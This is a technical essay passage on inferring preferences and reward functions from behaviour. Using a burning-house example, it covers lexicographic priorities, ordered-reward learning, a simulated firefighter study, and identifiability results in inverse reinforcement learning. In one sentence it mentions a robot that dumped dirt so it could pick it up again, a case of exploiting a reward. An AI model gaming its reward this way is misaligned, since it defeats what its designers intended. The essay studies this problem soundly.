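The same hurry leaves little time for reflection. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that fast intuitions and feelings drive ethical judgements more than conscious calculation. If he is right, a hurried choice may resemble everyday moral judgement fairly closely. But they also cite work suggesting that people often need complex reasoning when their emotions conflict, as they presumably do when someone has to abandon one of two things they love.

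The point about forced choices seems the most secure of these, because it does not depend on how well people think under pressure. But a forced choice may not reveal what someone values outside the emergency. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people may weigh values differently in different contexts. For example, a driver who usually wants to save time may put the environment first in densely populated areas. A fire could be another such context.

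### Three meanings of "first"

"The resident protected the laptop first" could mean that the laptop was *saved earliest*. It could also mean that the laptop was *weighted most*, so that the resident's reward function assigns the highest value to saving it. Or it could mean that the laptop has *absolute priority*, so that no quantity of albums would make up for losing it. Economists call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

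Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use an example to show how giving a value a large weight differs from giving it absolute priority. A driver cares about efficiency, measured by travel time, and sustainability, measured by fuel use. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. The driver therefore takes the motorway, which is slower, even though efficiency has the larger weight. A driver who gave efficiency absolute priority would go through the city.

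The weights in this example also depend on the units. If the efficiency scores were ten times as large, at −18 and −21, the driver would need a weight of 0.2 on efficiency instead of 2, and sustainability would have the larger weight even though the driver's preferences were the same. Saying that someone weights safety more than property therefore means little until we know what counts as one unit of each. Whole objects are easier to compare, since we can ask how many laptops the album is worth to the resident.

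### The order of rescue

The order in which someone saves things can differ greatly from how much weight they give them, though people easily infer one from the other. A simple calculation illustrates the difference using invented numbers, and is not meant to model real fires.

Each minute, the fire has a 0.1 probability of ending the rescue attempt by blocking the way or by injuring or killing the resident. The resident plans to fetch both the laptop, which takes 1 minute, and the album, which takes 5. An object is safe once it is outside. The probability $s$ of completing a retrieval before the fire ends the attempt is 0.9 for the laptop and $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ for the album.

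Now take any two objects, A and B, with values $v_A$ and $v_B$. If the resident fetches A first, A gets out with probability $s_A$. B gets out only if both retrievals succeed, which has probability $s_A s_B$. The expected values of the two orders are

$$\text{A first: } s_A v_A + s_A s_B v_B, \qquad \text{B first: } s_B v_B + s_A s_B v_A.$$

Fetching A first is better when the left-hand total is larger. Collecting the terms for each object gives $s_A(1-s_B)\,v_A > s_B(1-s_A)\,v_B$, and dividing both sides by $(1-s_A)(1-s_B)$ gives the rule

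$$v_A \, \frac{s_A}{1-s_A} \;>\; v_B \, \frac{s_B}{1-s_B}.$$

The multiplier $s/(1-s)$ is 9 for the laptop and about 1.44 for the album, so the resident should fetch the laptop first whenever it is worth more than $1.44/9 \approx 0.16$ times as much as the album. For example, a resident who values the album at 3 and the laptop at 1 should still fetch the laptop first, because that order has an expected value of 2.49, against 2.30 for fetching the album first.

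If the resident fetches the album first, however, the observer learns much more. That order makes sense only if the album is worth more than 6.2 laptops. A more dangerous fire widens the gap between the two inferences:

| Chance per minute that the attempt ends | Laptop first: the laptop is worth more than | Album first: the album is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 albums | 5.1 laptops |
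| 0.1 | 0.16 albums | 6.2 laptops |
| 0.3 | 0.09 albums | 11.5 laptops |

Higher danger gives almost everyone a good reason to take the nearer object, so taking it reveals less about what they value, and walking past it to reach the farther one reveals more.

The value of the resident's own life does not appear in the rule. Let $D$ be the loss to the resident if the fire ends the attempt, including the chance of dying. Both orders involve the same six minutes of exposure, so both have an expected loss of $(1 - s_A s_B)D$, which cancels out of the comparison.

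It does matter for the decision to go in at all. Fetching a single object is worthwhile only if $s v > (1-s)D$, or $v\,s/(1-s) > D$. For the album, $v$ must be more than $0.69D$. Suppose that the fire usually just blocks the stairs and kills the resident in one out of a hundred failed attempts, so that $D$ is a hundredth of the value of the resident's life. A resident who knows the risk and goes in for the album then values it at about 0.7 per cent of their own life or more. That seems a lot for an album, and the resident may have misjudged the risk.

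The result also depends on the plan to fetch both objects. If there is time for only one trip, the album involves more exposure than the laptop and $D$ no longer cancels. The resident should then take the laptop when

$$0.9\,v_{\text{laptop}} + 0.31\,D > 0.59\,v_{\text{album}}.$$

If $D$ is zero, choosing the album shows that it is worth more than 1.5 laptops. If $D$ equals the value of five laptops, choosing the album shows that it is worth more than 4.1 laptops. An observer who sees only the first trip would need to know whether the resident meant to come back.

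### Absolute priority

Suppose the parent needs five minutes to retrieve a child instead of an album. By the same arithmetic, a parent who goes for the child first shows only that the child is worth more than 6.2 laptops. Most parents would find that figure absurd, and many would say that no number of laptops could make up for the child. But a parent who valued the child at seven laptops would carry out the rescue in the same order.

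The limit is higher when saving the laptop would take less time. If the laptop is beside an open window and the parent could throw it to safety in one second, ignoring it shows that the parent values the child at more than about 395 laptops. If throwing it would take a tenth of a second, the limit rises to nearly 4,000, and it stays finite however short the delay.

A large enough weight on death can produce the same choices as absolute priority in any finite set of decisions. Suppose an observer records choices between plans that differ in their risk of death by at least 0.001, and the possessions at stake are worth at most 3 in total. A resident with any weight on death above $3/0.001 = 3{,}000$ would then always choose the safer plan, as would one who gave survival absolute priority. To tell the two apart, the observer needs choices over smaller risks. A resident with a weight of 10,000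 would accept a one in 10,000 risk of death to gain possessions worth 3, but would refuse a risk of one in 1,000. A resident who gave survival absolute priority would refuse both.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state exactly when no single number can represent such preferences. They start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about gambles, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached. The theorem has four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness), and their comparisons never go round in a circle (transitivity). Mixing the same third gamble into both options in the same proportion does not change which one they prefer (independence). If they rank three gambles from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). Anyone who meets these conditions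 acts as though they gave each outcome a single number and chose the gamble with the highest average.

Absolute priority violates continuity. Suppose the best outcome is getting out with both objects, the middle one is getting out with only the laptop, and the worst is death. Continuity requires some gamble between the best outcome and death to be exactly as good as getting out with only the laptop. For someone who gives survival absolute priority, no gamble meets this requirement, because it is worse than the middle outcome if it carries any chance of death and better if it carries none. Shakerinava and colleagues call their version of absolute priority Safety First, which says that a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe gamble.

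In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that people who meet all the conditions except continuity still act as though they were maximising the average of a list of numbers, with lists compared in dictionary order. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough under Safety First, provided the other conditions hold and continuity holds among the safe gambles. Each safe outcome gets the pair $(0, u)$, where $u$ is its ordinary value, and the unsafe outcome gets $(-1, 0)$. The first number's average over a gamble is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The person compares gambles by this average first, and by the average of the second number only if the first averages are equal.

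A single number cannot do the same job if at least two safe outcomes differ in value and the person cares about every difference in risk, however small. For each level of risk below certain death, the number for "this risk, and otherwise both objects" must be higher than the number for "this risk, and otherwise only the laptop". Each level of risk therefore has a gap between its two numbers, and these gaps cannot overlap, because a lower risk always wins. Every gap contains a fraction, so there cannot be more gaps than fractions. But there are more levels of risk between 0 and 1 than fractions, since the fractions can be arranged in a numbered list and the levels of risk cannot, so the number line cannot hold a separate gap for every level of risk.

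This proof needs infinitely many levels of risk, which no record of behaviour contains. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. They also prove that, with suitable discounting, a finite decision problem with ordered rewards is like an ordinary one in having a policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting state. An observer therefore can't expect to detect absolute priority by looking for erratic behaviour.

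Few people can give their own survival absolute priority. Someone who did would never cross a road to buy milk if staying at home were even slightly safer. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that cannot be traded off may be less common in practice. It is more believable that a person would ignore small differences in risk but refuse to compromise on large ones.

### Inferring ordered rewards from preferences

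*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a method for learning preferences of this kind from a set of comparisons, each recording which of two alternatives someone preferred. The method infers several reward functions $r_1, r_2, \dots$ in order of priority, each with a threshold $\varepsilon_i$ below which the person treats a difference as negligible.

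For reward function $i$, the probability that the person considers $x$ significantly better than $y$ is

$$P(x \succ_i y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(x) - r_i(y) - \varepsilon_i)}}.$$

The constant $\alpha_i$ plays the same part as the inverse temperature. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the probability that $x$ is significantly worse, and whatever remains is the probability that the difference is negligible. The person decides by $r_1$ if the difference there is significant, and otherwise moves on to $r_2$. With two reward functions, this gives

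$$P(x \succ y) = P(x \succ_1 y) + P(x \equiv_1 y)\,P(x \succ_2 y),$$

where $x \equiv_1 y$ means that the difference in $r_1$ is negligible.

For example, let $r_1$ measure the resident's safety and $r_2$ the keepsakes saved, with both thresholds at 1 and both $\alpha$s at 5. Plan $x$ is safer by 0.2, but plan $y$ saves keepsakes worth 2 more. The resident treats the difference in safety as negligible with probability 0.98 and then almost always chooses $y$, so the overall probability of preferring $y$ is 0.975. If plan $x$ were safer by 2 instead, the resident would choose it with probability 0.993, which would hardly change even if plan $y$ saved a thousand albums.

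The method searches for the reward functions, thresholds and order of priority that make the observed comparisons most probable. Older methods needed a list of relevant attributes in advance and learned only their order.

Thresholds can also produce cyclic preferences. Hüyük and colleagues give three alternatives with scores of (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2) on the two rewards, with thresholds of 1. Neighbouring alternatives differ by only 0.6 on the first, more important reward, so the person chooses by the second reward and prefers the first alternative to the second and the second to the third. But the third scores 1.2 higher than the first on the more important reward, so the person prefers the third to the first. No single reward function can produce these preferences. The cycle appears only if choices are fairly consistent. At the stated setting of $\alpha = 1$, the first two preferences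 have probabilities of only 0.48, but at $\alpha = 5$ they rise to 0.87.

The researchers tested the ordered method on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts wanted to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above a safe level first, and to shrink the tumour second. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, the ordered method predicted new preferences with 92.4 per cent accuracy. A method that fitted one reward function to the same comparisons reached 89.1 per cent. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, which learned from the treatments themselves, reached 88.1 per cent, although the simulated clinicians chose at random half the time. The advantage is modest, and the ordered method's accuracy varied by about 2.7 percentage points between repetitions.

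When the researchers repeated the test with experts who had a single reward function, the two methods that used comparisons predicted about equally well, at 96.9 per cent for ordered rewards and 97.0 per cent for a single reward. An ordered model can also imitate ordinary trade-offs, so its good predictions are not evidence that someone has absolute priorities. It is more useful to know whether it predicts better than a single-reward model.

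Hüyük and colleagues also applied the method to real records of liver transplants in the United States in 2019, with 4,070 patients, 3,942 organs and about 2.45 million comparisons. They measured a patient's need by how long the patient would probably survive without a transplant, and the benefit by how many extra days the organ would probably add. The single reward function treated one day of need as equivalent to about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference in need. The ordered version was

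$$r_1 = 0.0001 \cdot \text{benefit} + 0.0139 \cdot \text{need}, \qquad r_2 = 0.0562 \cdot \text{benefit} + 0.0002 \cdot \text{need},$$

with a threshold of 0.8944 on $r_1$. Dividing the threshold by 0.0139 gives about 64 days. The researchers conclude that no benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. This is not quite absolute, because benefit has a tiny weight in $r_1$. According to the published coefficients, about 5,000 extra days of benefit could still overcome a difference in need of 100 days.

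The result fits the American system, which offers organs to patients according to how sick they are and then lets clinicians refuse an organ in the hope of a more beneficial one later. This is encouraging for the method. But the inferred priority is at least partly a rule of the allocation system, and it might not match what any individual doctor values. Similarly, a priority inferred from the choices of a firefighter who follows a protocol could partly reflect the protocol and might not match the firefighter's own values.

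Lower priorities are especially hard to detect. In another simulation, Hüyük and colleagues gave an artificial agent ten ordered rewards and generated 10,000 comparisons. Predictions improved most when the second and third reward functions were added and stopped improving after the seventh, because the last few rewards rarely decided a comparison. The same problem would arise in a fire if a resident put survival far above everything else. Large differences in risk would decide most choices, and the observer would learn how the resident valued the album and the laptop only when the routes to them were about equally dangerous.

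### Simulated firefighters

The study by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues comes closest to inferring values from behaviour in a fire. It simulates a firefighter with two values in a burning high-rise. *Professionalism* means following good practice, such as preparing equipment before fighting the fire. *Proximity* means saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. The simulation has seven actions and 1,200 states, which describe factors such as the intensity of the fire, the number of people present and the firefighter's health.

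The researchers wrote a table of rewards for two values, proximity and professionalism. Evacuating an occupied floor always scores 1 for proximity, but its score for professionalism falls as the fire gets more intense. Finding out about the state of the building scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. Any step that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores −1 for both. The firefighter's own survival therefore has a finite weight in this simulation, not absolute priority.

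The method has two stages. In the first, a neural network learns what each value means from 10,000 pairs of simulated call-outs, each 50 actions long. For every pair, the network receives a number between 0 and 1 showing how much better one call-out expresses the value than the other. The researchers use comparisons here because behaviour alone reveals too little about rejected options. If someone always chooses $a$ over $b$ and $c$, an observer cannot tell how they rank $b$ and $c$. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that rewards learned from behaviour might separate only the best conduct from the rest.

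In the second stage, maximum entropy deep IRL infers how much weight a firefighter gives each value from how often they take each action in each state. The researchers tested six simulated firefighters, ranging from one who cared only about proximity to one who cared only about professionalism.

The inferred weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones. For example, the method recovered weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800. On 1,000 random pairs of call-outs, the learned reward functions matched the firefighters' true preferences more than 99 per cent of the time.

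These results are impressive, but the test was easy in several ways. The comparisons in the first stage came directly from the true rewards, so they were more precise than human raters could make them. In the second stage, the algorithm received the exact frequencies of each firefighter's actions, calculated from the true policy, instead of estimating them from a sample of call-outs. The simulated firefighters also chose actions by the same soft version of optimal choice that the algorithm assumes, so its model of their behaviour was correct by construction.

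Exact frequencies matter because the firefighters behaved quite similarly. The one who cared only about professionalism averaged 4.89 on professionalism and 2.91 on proximity, while the one who cared only about proximity averaged 4.26 and 3.51. An observer with records of only a few real call-outs might struggle to tell even these two extremes apart, let alone firefighters with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

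The same researchers applied the method to drivers' routes and found that it could infer the wrong values even from perfect data. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The method inferred weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet reproduced the driver's behaviour exactly. Fast roads also tended to use less fuel, so the choice of route could not show whether the driver cared about speed or fuel. A choice made in an emergency can be ambiguous in the same way. Saving the laptop may protect both the resident's livelihood and the only copies of recent photographs.

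The study assumes that values primarily guide its agents. In effect, this gives those values, as a group, absolute priority, so the agents consider anything else, including personal needs and goals, only to break ties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe this assumption as a limitation, and they have not yet tested the method on real sequences of decisions.

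## Why even perfectly rational behaviour fits many rewards

Stress and poor planning cannot explain all of the ambiguity in behaviour, as the simulated driver's misread values show. To see what remains without them, suppose that the resident of the burning house plans perfectly and that the observer knows this. The observer also knows the layout of the house, the odds of each action's outcomes, the discount factor and what the resident would do in every state. No real observer knows this much, but any ambiguity that remains under these conditions will also affect observers who know less. The next section drops the assumption of perfect planning.

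### Ambiguity that experiments can and cannot remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. In *representational unidentifiability*, two reward functions would make a person act identically in every possible environment, because they are just different ways of writing down the same wants. In *experimental unidentifiability*, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the observer watched the person but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so a further experiment could tell them apart.

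In their setting, the reward depends only on the state in which the person arrives. They prove that two such reward functions $R$ and $R'$ are equivalent in every environment exactly when

$$R' = \alpha R + c, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Multiplying every reward by $\alpha$ changes the units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding $c$ to each is like giving the resident a background income that doesn't depend on what they do. That income has to continue after the resident leaves the house, because a bonus only for minutes spent indoors would be a reason to linger.

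Amin and Singh argue that this ambiguity is superficial. They are right when the goal is to predict one person's choices, but the ambiguity matters more when an observer compares people. If the album is worth 10 to the resident and 5 to a neighbour, the resident doesn't necessarily care about it twice as much, because the two numbers may be in different units.

No number of experiments can rule out a constant reward, because any behaviour is consistent with being indifferent to every outcome. Amin and Singh therefore count a method as successful if it identifies every non-constant reward function, up to a positive scaling factor and an added constant. This convention seems reasonable for house fires, since people in a fire are rarely indifferent to what happens to them.

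### Potential shaping

A less obvious ambiguity can arise when rewards depend on the whole step, not just on where it ends. Suppose the resident is in the hall, the laptop is in the study, and the study has its own door to the outside. Going straight from the hall to the outside has a reward of 5. Going from the hall to the study has a reward of 0, and going from the study to the outside has a reward of 10, because the resident comes out with the laptop. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route through the study is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the resident takes it.

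Now suppose that entering the study gives a reward of 9 and leaving it gives 0, while going straight outside still gives 5. The route through the study is worth $9 + 0.9 \times 0 = 9$, as before, so the resident behaves in the same way. But while the resident wants to get the laptop out on the original *laptop reading*, on the new *study reading* the resident wants to be in the study and gains nothing by leaving it afterwards.

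The two reward functions differ by *potential shaping*. To shape a reward function, the observer picks any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and changes the reward for each step to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the example, the study has a potential of 10 and the other states have a potential of 0. Entering the study adds $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ to the reward, raising it from 0 to 9. Leaving the study subtracts 10, lowering the reward from 10 to 0.

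Adding up the changes along any course of events shows why behaviour stays the same:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The resident gains each state's potential on arriving and loses the same discounted amount on leaving, so only the starting state's potential remains. The total reward of every plan from that state changes by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Skalse and Abate credit Andrew Ng and colleagues, who introduced potential shaping in 1999, with proving that it preserves optimal policies under every transition model.

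Adding a constant to the reward is a simple case of potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$ to the reward at every step. Adding a constant is the only potential shaping possible in Amin and Singh's setting, where the reward can depend only on the state the person arrives in. Potentials that differ between states would make it depend on the state the person left as well.

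### A blocked door

The difference between the two readings starts to matter in practice when the house changes. Suppose a fallen beam blocks the study's outer door, and the fire closes off the hall behind anyone who goes in. A person who enters the study can then no longer get out.

The observer has never seen the resident stay in the study, so assumes a reward of zero for staying. On the laptop reading, the study then offers no reward, and the observer correctly predicts that the resident will go straight outside for a reward of 5. On the study reading, entering still gives a reward of 9 and staying has no penalty, so the observer predicts that the resident will enter the study, a dead end, and stay there while the house burns.

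The mistake comes from setting the reward for staying in the study to 0 on the study reading. If that reward is 0 on the laptop reading, the shaping formula makes it $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$ per step on the study reading. With discounting, a reward of −1 at every step forever totals −10, so entering the study is worth $9 + 0.9 \times (-10) = 0$, just as on the laptop reading. An observer who shaped every reward consistently, including those for steps that never happened, would make the right prediction on either reading. But the outer door always opened in the original house, so an observer with only the data from that house has no reason to prefer −1 to 0.

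Zero is also a natural guess. For instance, the penalty in Ng and Russell's original algorithm favours reward functions that are zero in most states. But if the fire leaves the hall open and walking back to it has a reward of zero, the resident could earn 9 at every second step by going in and out of the study. This would be worth about 47 in total, so the observer would make the even stranger prediction that the resident will pace back and forth until the house collapses. The robot that dumped dirt to pick it up again exploited the same kind of gap in its reward.

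### Hopes and fears with the same average

Uncertain results add a further ambiguity, because different rewards can give an action the same average value. Suppose that a resident who goes upstairs for the album has a 0.8 probability of getting out with it and is otherwise trapped, while leaving at once has a reward of 1. A *fearful* resident values getting out with the album at 10 and being trapped at −20, so going upstairs is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ on average. A *calm* resident values these outcomes at 5 and 0, which also gives $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, so both go upstairs.

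In a house where the attempt succeeds only half the time, going upstairs is worth −5 on average to the fearful resident and 2.5 to the calm one, so only the calm one goes. An observer could not have predicted this difference from their behaviour in the original house, because a perfect planner acts on the average reward of each action, and those averages were the same for both residents there.

Skalse and Abate call such a change *S′-redistribution* because it moves reward between the possible next states $s'$ without changing the average. It can also assign any reward to a step that has zero probability in the observed environment. In the blocked-door example, potential shaping alone would have done no harm, but the observer combined it with an arbitrary reward for a step that could not have occurred in the original house.

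### What each behavioural model identifies

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which reward functions an observer can tell apart with unlimited data from a single environment. They consider people who act optimally, people who are Boltzmann-rational, and people who follow a *maximum causal entropy* policy. The last of these maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices spread out:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\bigr)\Bigr],$$

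where $H$ is the entropy of the person's choice in each state and $\alpha$ is the weight on it. This may sound like an odd thing to want, but Skalse and Abate suggest that it roughly describes someone who avoids plans that a small mistake would ruin. A traveller might take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections, in case they miss one.

Two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy, or the same maximum causal entropy policy, exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution or both. The behaviour determines everything else about the reward function, including its scale, as long as the observer knows how random the person's choices are. For example, doubling every reward would make a Boltzmann-rational resident choose the better option more consistently, and the observer could see that.

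An optimal policy reveals much less about the reward, because it shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. In the study example, the reward for going straight outside could be 5, 8 or −100, and an optimal resident would still go through the study every time. A Boltzmann-rational resident with an inverse temperature of 1 would go through the study 98 per cent of the time if the reward for the direct exit were 5, and 73 per cent if it were 8. An observer can infer from these occasional mistakes how close the decision was.

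The difference could matter a great deal in another fire. If the study were already burning, a resident whose reward for using the direct exit was 5 would use it, while one whose reward was −100 would rather stay in the hall, assuming the reward for staying there was zero.

In general, the observer of an optimal policy can invent any value $\psi(s)$ for each state and construct a reward function to match. Each optimal action must satisfy

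$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\bigr] = \psi(s),$$

and every other action may have any reward that makes the left-hand side smaller. Skalse and Abate prove that these are exactly the reward functions with the same optimal actions.

Even this result assumes that the observer knows which actions tie for best. A resident who finds two exits equally good may always use the front door out of habit. The observer then cannot tell whether the back door is worse or just as good, and may pick a reward function whose optimal policies differ from the resident's.

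### One free number for every state

The proof for maximum causal entropy policies is short enough to sketch. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on an earlier result for rewards that depend only on the state and action. With the weight on entropy set to 1, the observer can choose any number $v(s)$ for each state and define

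$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Under this reward function, the resident's observed policy is optimal and $v$ is the value of each state. Adding the discounted future value to $r(s,a)$ cancels its last term and leaves $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Exponentiating $Q(s,a)$ and summing over all actions gives $e^{v(s)}$, because the action probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm of that sum is $v(s)$, so $v$ satisfies the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution. The optimal policy gives each action probability $e^{Q(s,a) - v(s)}$, which equals $\pi(a \mid s)$.

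Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the reward function $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which analysts use as a starting point in the classification method. Any other $v$ adds potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states, with $-v$ as the potential.

A house with 100 states and four actions has 400 unknown rewards. The policy gives three independent probabilities in each state, since the fourth follows from the others, so the observer has 300 probabilities to determine 400 rewards. This leaves 100 free choices, which are the values $v(s)$. Watching the resident for longer in the same house would make the estimates of the 300 probabilities more precise but would not add new ones.

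### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity does little harm in the original house. Skalse and Abate show that all reward functions compatible with a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy rank the possible policies there in the same order. If the policy is optimal and we know which actions are tied for best, the compatible reward functions have the same best policies but usually rank the rest differently.

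Different changes to the environment expose different ambiguities:

| Change to the reward function | Example | When it can change an optimal person's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| New units or a constant added to every step | Rewards in cents instead of dollars | Never |
| Potential shaping | Wanting to be in the study instead of wanting the laptop out | When the discount factor changes |
| S′-redistribution | A calm resident instead of a fearful one | When the transition model changes |
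| Lower rewards for rejected actions | A direct exit worth −100 instead of 5 | When the transition model or discount factor changes |

If the resident became so impatient that the discount factor fell to 0.4, the route through the study would be worth only $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ on the laptop reading, so the resident would go straight outside. The route would still be worth 9 on the study reading. A more dangerous fire could have much the same effect, because a reward that the resident may not live to collect counts for less.

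Skalse and Abate prove that small changes in the environment can cause large errors. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where two functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. For any policy in the original environment, some of the reward functions that fit it are arbitrarily close to a distance of 1 from each other in the new environment, even if the odds differ between the two environments at only a single step.

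For example, the fearful resident could value getting out with the album at 210 and being trapped at −820, and going upstairs would still be worth $0.8 \times 210 - 0.2 \times 820 = 4$ on average. If the chance of success fell from 0.8 to 0.79, the average would drop to −6.3, and the resident would leave at once. With the original values of 10 and −20, the same change would reduce the average only from 4 to 3.7.

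An observer could avoid this worst case by assuming that rewards are moderate. If every reward lies between −20 and 20, moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another can change the average reward by at most 0.4. Assuming moderate rewards is sensible for many everyday choices, but much less convincing in a fire, where one possible outcome is death, which most people presumably consider hundreds of times worse than losing an album.

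### Watching the same person in several environments

Watching the resident somewhere else can rule out some rewards, but not all. If the resident goes straight outside when a beam has blocked the study's outer door, the observer can reject the version of the study reading in which staying there carries no penalty. The observer still can't reject the version in which staying carries a penalty of 1 per step. That version predicts the same behaviour as the laptop reading in every house, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

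Amin and Singh illustrate the idea with a maze. An agent always takes the shortest path to a square $x$, and sometimes passes through a square $y$ on the way. The observer cannot tell from this whether the agent also likes $y$, but can find out by moving the walls. A further arrangement shows that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most four steps away. With a discount factor of 0.8, choosing $y$ at four steps over $x$ at 11 would mean that $y$ is worth more than about a fifth as much as $x$, since $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$.

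They then consider an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely and see the agent's whole policy each time. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by elimination. In each pair of states, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state, and its choice shows which it prefers. One experiment can test many separate pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates.

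In each remaining state, the experimenter next offers the agent a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The experimenter raises $\alpha$ if the agent gambles and lowers it if the agent stays, until the agent is indifferent. The state's reward is then $1-\alpha$, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

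The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven rounds of gambles. That is few, but each experiment reveals the agent's choice in all 100 states.

The gambles resemble those in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and fail for the same people. If a resident gave survival absolute priority, the experimenter would keep lowering $\alpha$ towards zero and would conclude that escaping with only the laptop was as good as escaping with both objects.

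Amin and Singh consider so much control unrealistic, and also study experimenters who must choose from a fixed set of environments. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. They prove that it needs only slightly more experiments, by a logarithmic factor, than the best possible strategy. In simulations, the experimenter could build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 each and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they tried produced estimates whose largest error for any square averaged more than 5.

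### How different the environments must be

Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition under which two environments are enough to determine a reward that depends on state and action, up to an added constant. They assume that the observer knows the maximum causal entropy policy in both environments and that both policies come from the same reward function. Each environment leaves one free number per state, so two houses with the same 100 states and four actions leave 200. Both houses must give the same reward for each of the 400 combinations of state and action, which gives 400 equations. If the houses differ enough, these equations fix all the free numbers except one, which is the added constant.

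For $n$ states and $m$ actions, with $P^i_a$ as the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in house $i$, the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

The rank counts how many of the equations are independent. Two identical houses with the same discount factor fail the test because the second house's equations only repeat the first's. Small changes, such as blocking a single door, also fail. If the discount factor is the same, each changed combination of state and action can remove at most one of the 100 free numbers, so the second house must differ from the first in at least 99 such combinations.

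The houses can also be the same if the residents' discount factors differ and the available actions lead to sufficiently different places. An observer could then learn from a patient resident and an impatient one, but only if both wanted exactly the same things.

Some rewards remain hidden however many environments the observer studies. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem that contains an *exogenous variable*, which develops from its own previous value regardless of what the person does. Weather is an example, and they cite wildfire management as a setting with such variables. Suppose the resident hates smoke but cannot change how much there is. The smoke makes every plan worse by the same amount, so the resident's dislike of it never affects a choice. The observer can predict the resident's choices without knowing about this dislike until somebody gives the resident a fire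 extinguisher. The observer then does not know how much risk the resident would take to put out the fire.

It helps to restrict the reward function, for example by assuming that the resident cares only about getting the album out, getting the laptop out and not being trapped. The observer then has three unknown weights to infer instead of 400 unknown rewards, and the environments need not differ so much. But the observer has to choose the right features, and may not be able to tell from behaviour in the original house that one is missing.

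The rank condition can also mislead when applied to real data, because the observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can easily change the rank. Two identical houses may appear to differ enough to meet the condition because the observer estimated their risks slightly differently. Rolland and colleagues therefore provide a separate condition for estimated probabilities.

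### Choosing the next environment

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. In each round, the learner chooses from a fixed set of environments and requests a batch of demonstrations. They measure how informative an environment is by how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the reward. If the staircase has already collapsed, the resident will act the same way however much they value the album, so no number of demonstrations in that house can reveal its value to them.

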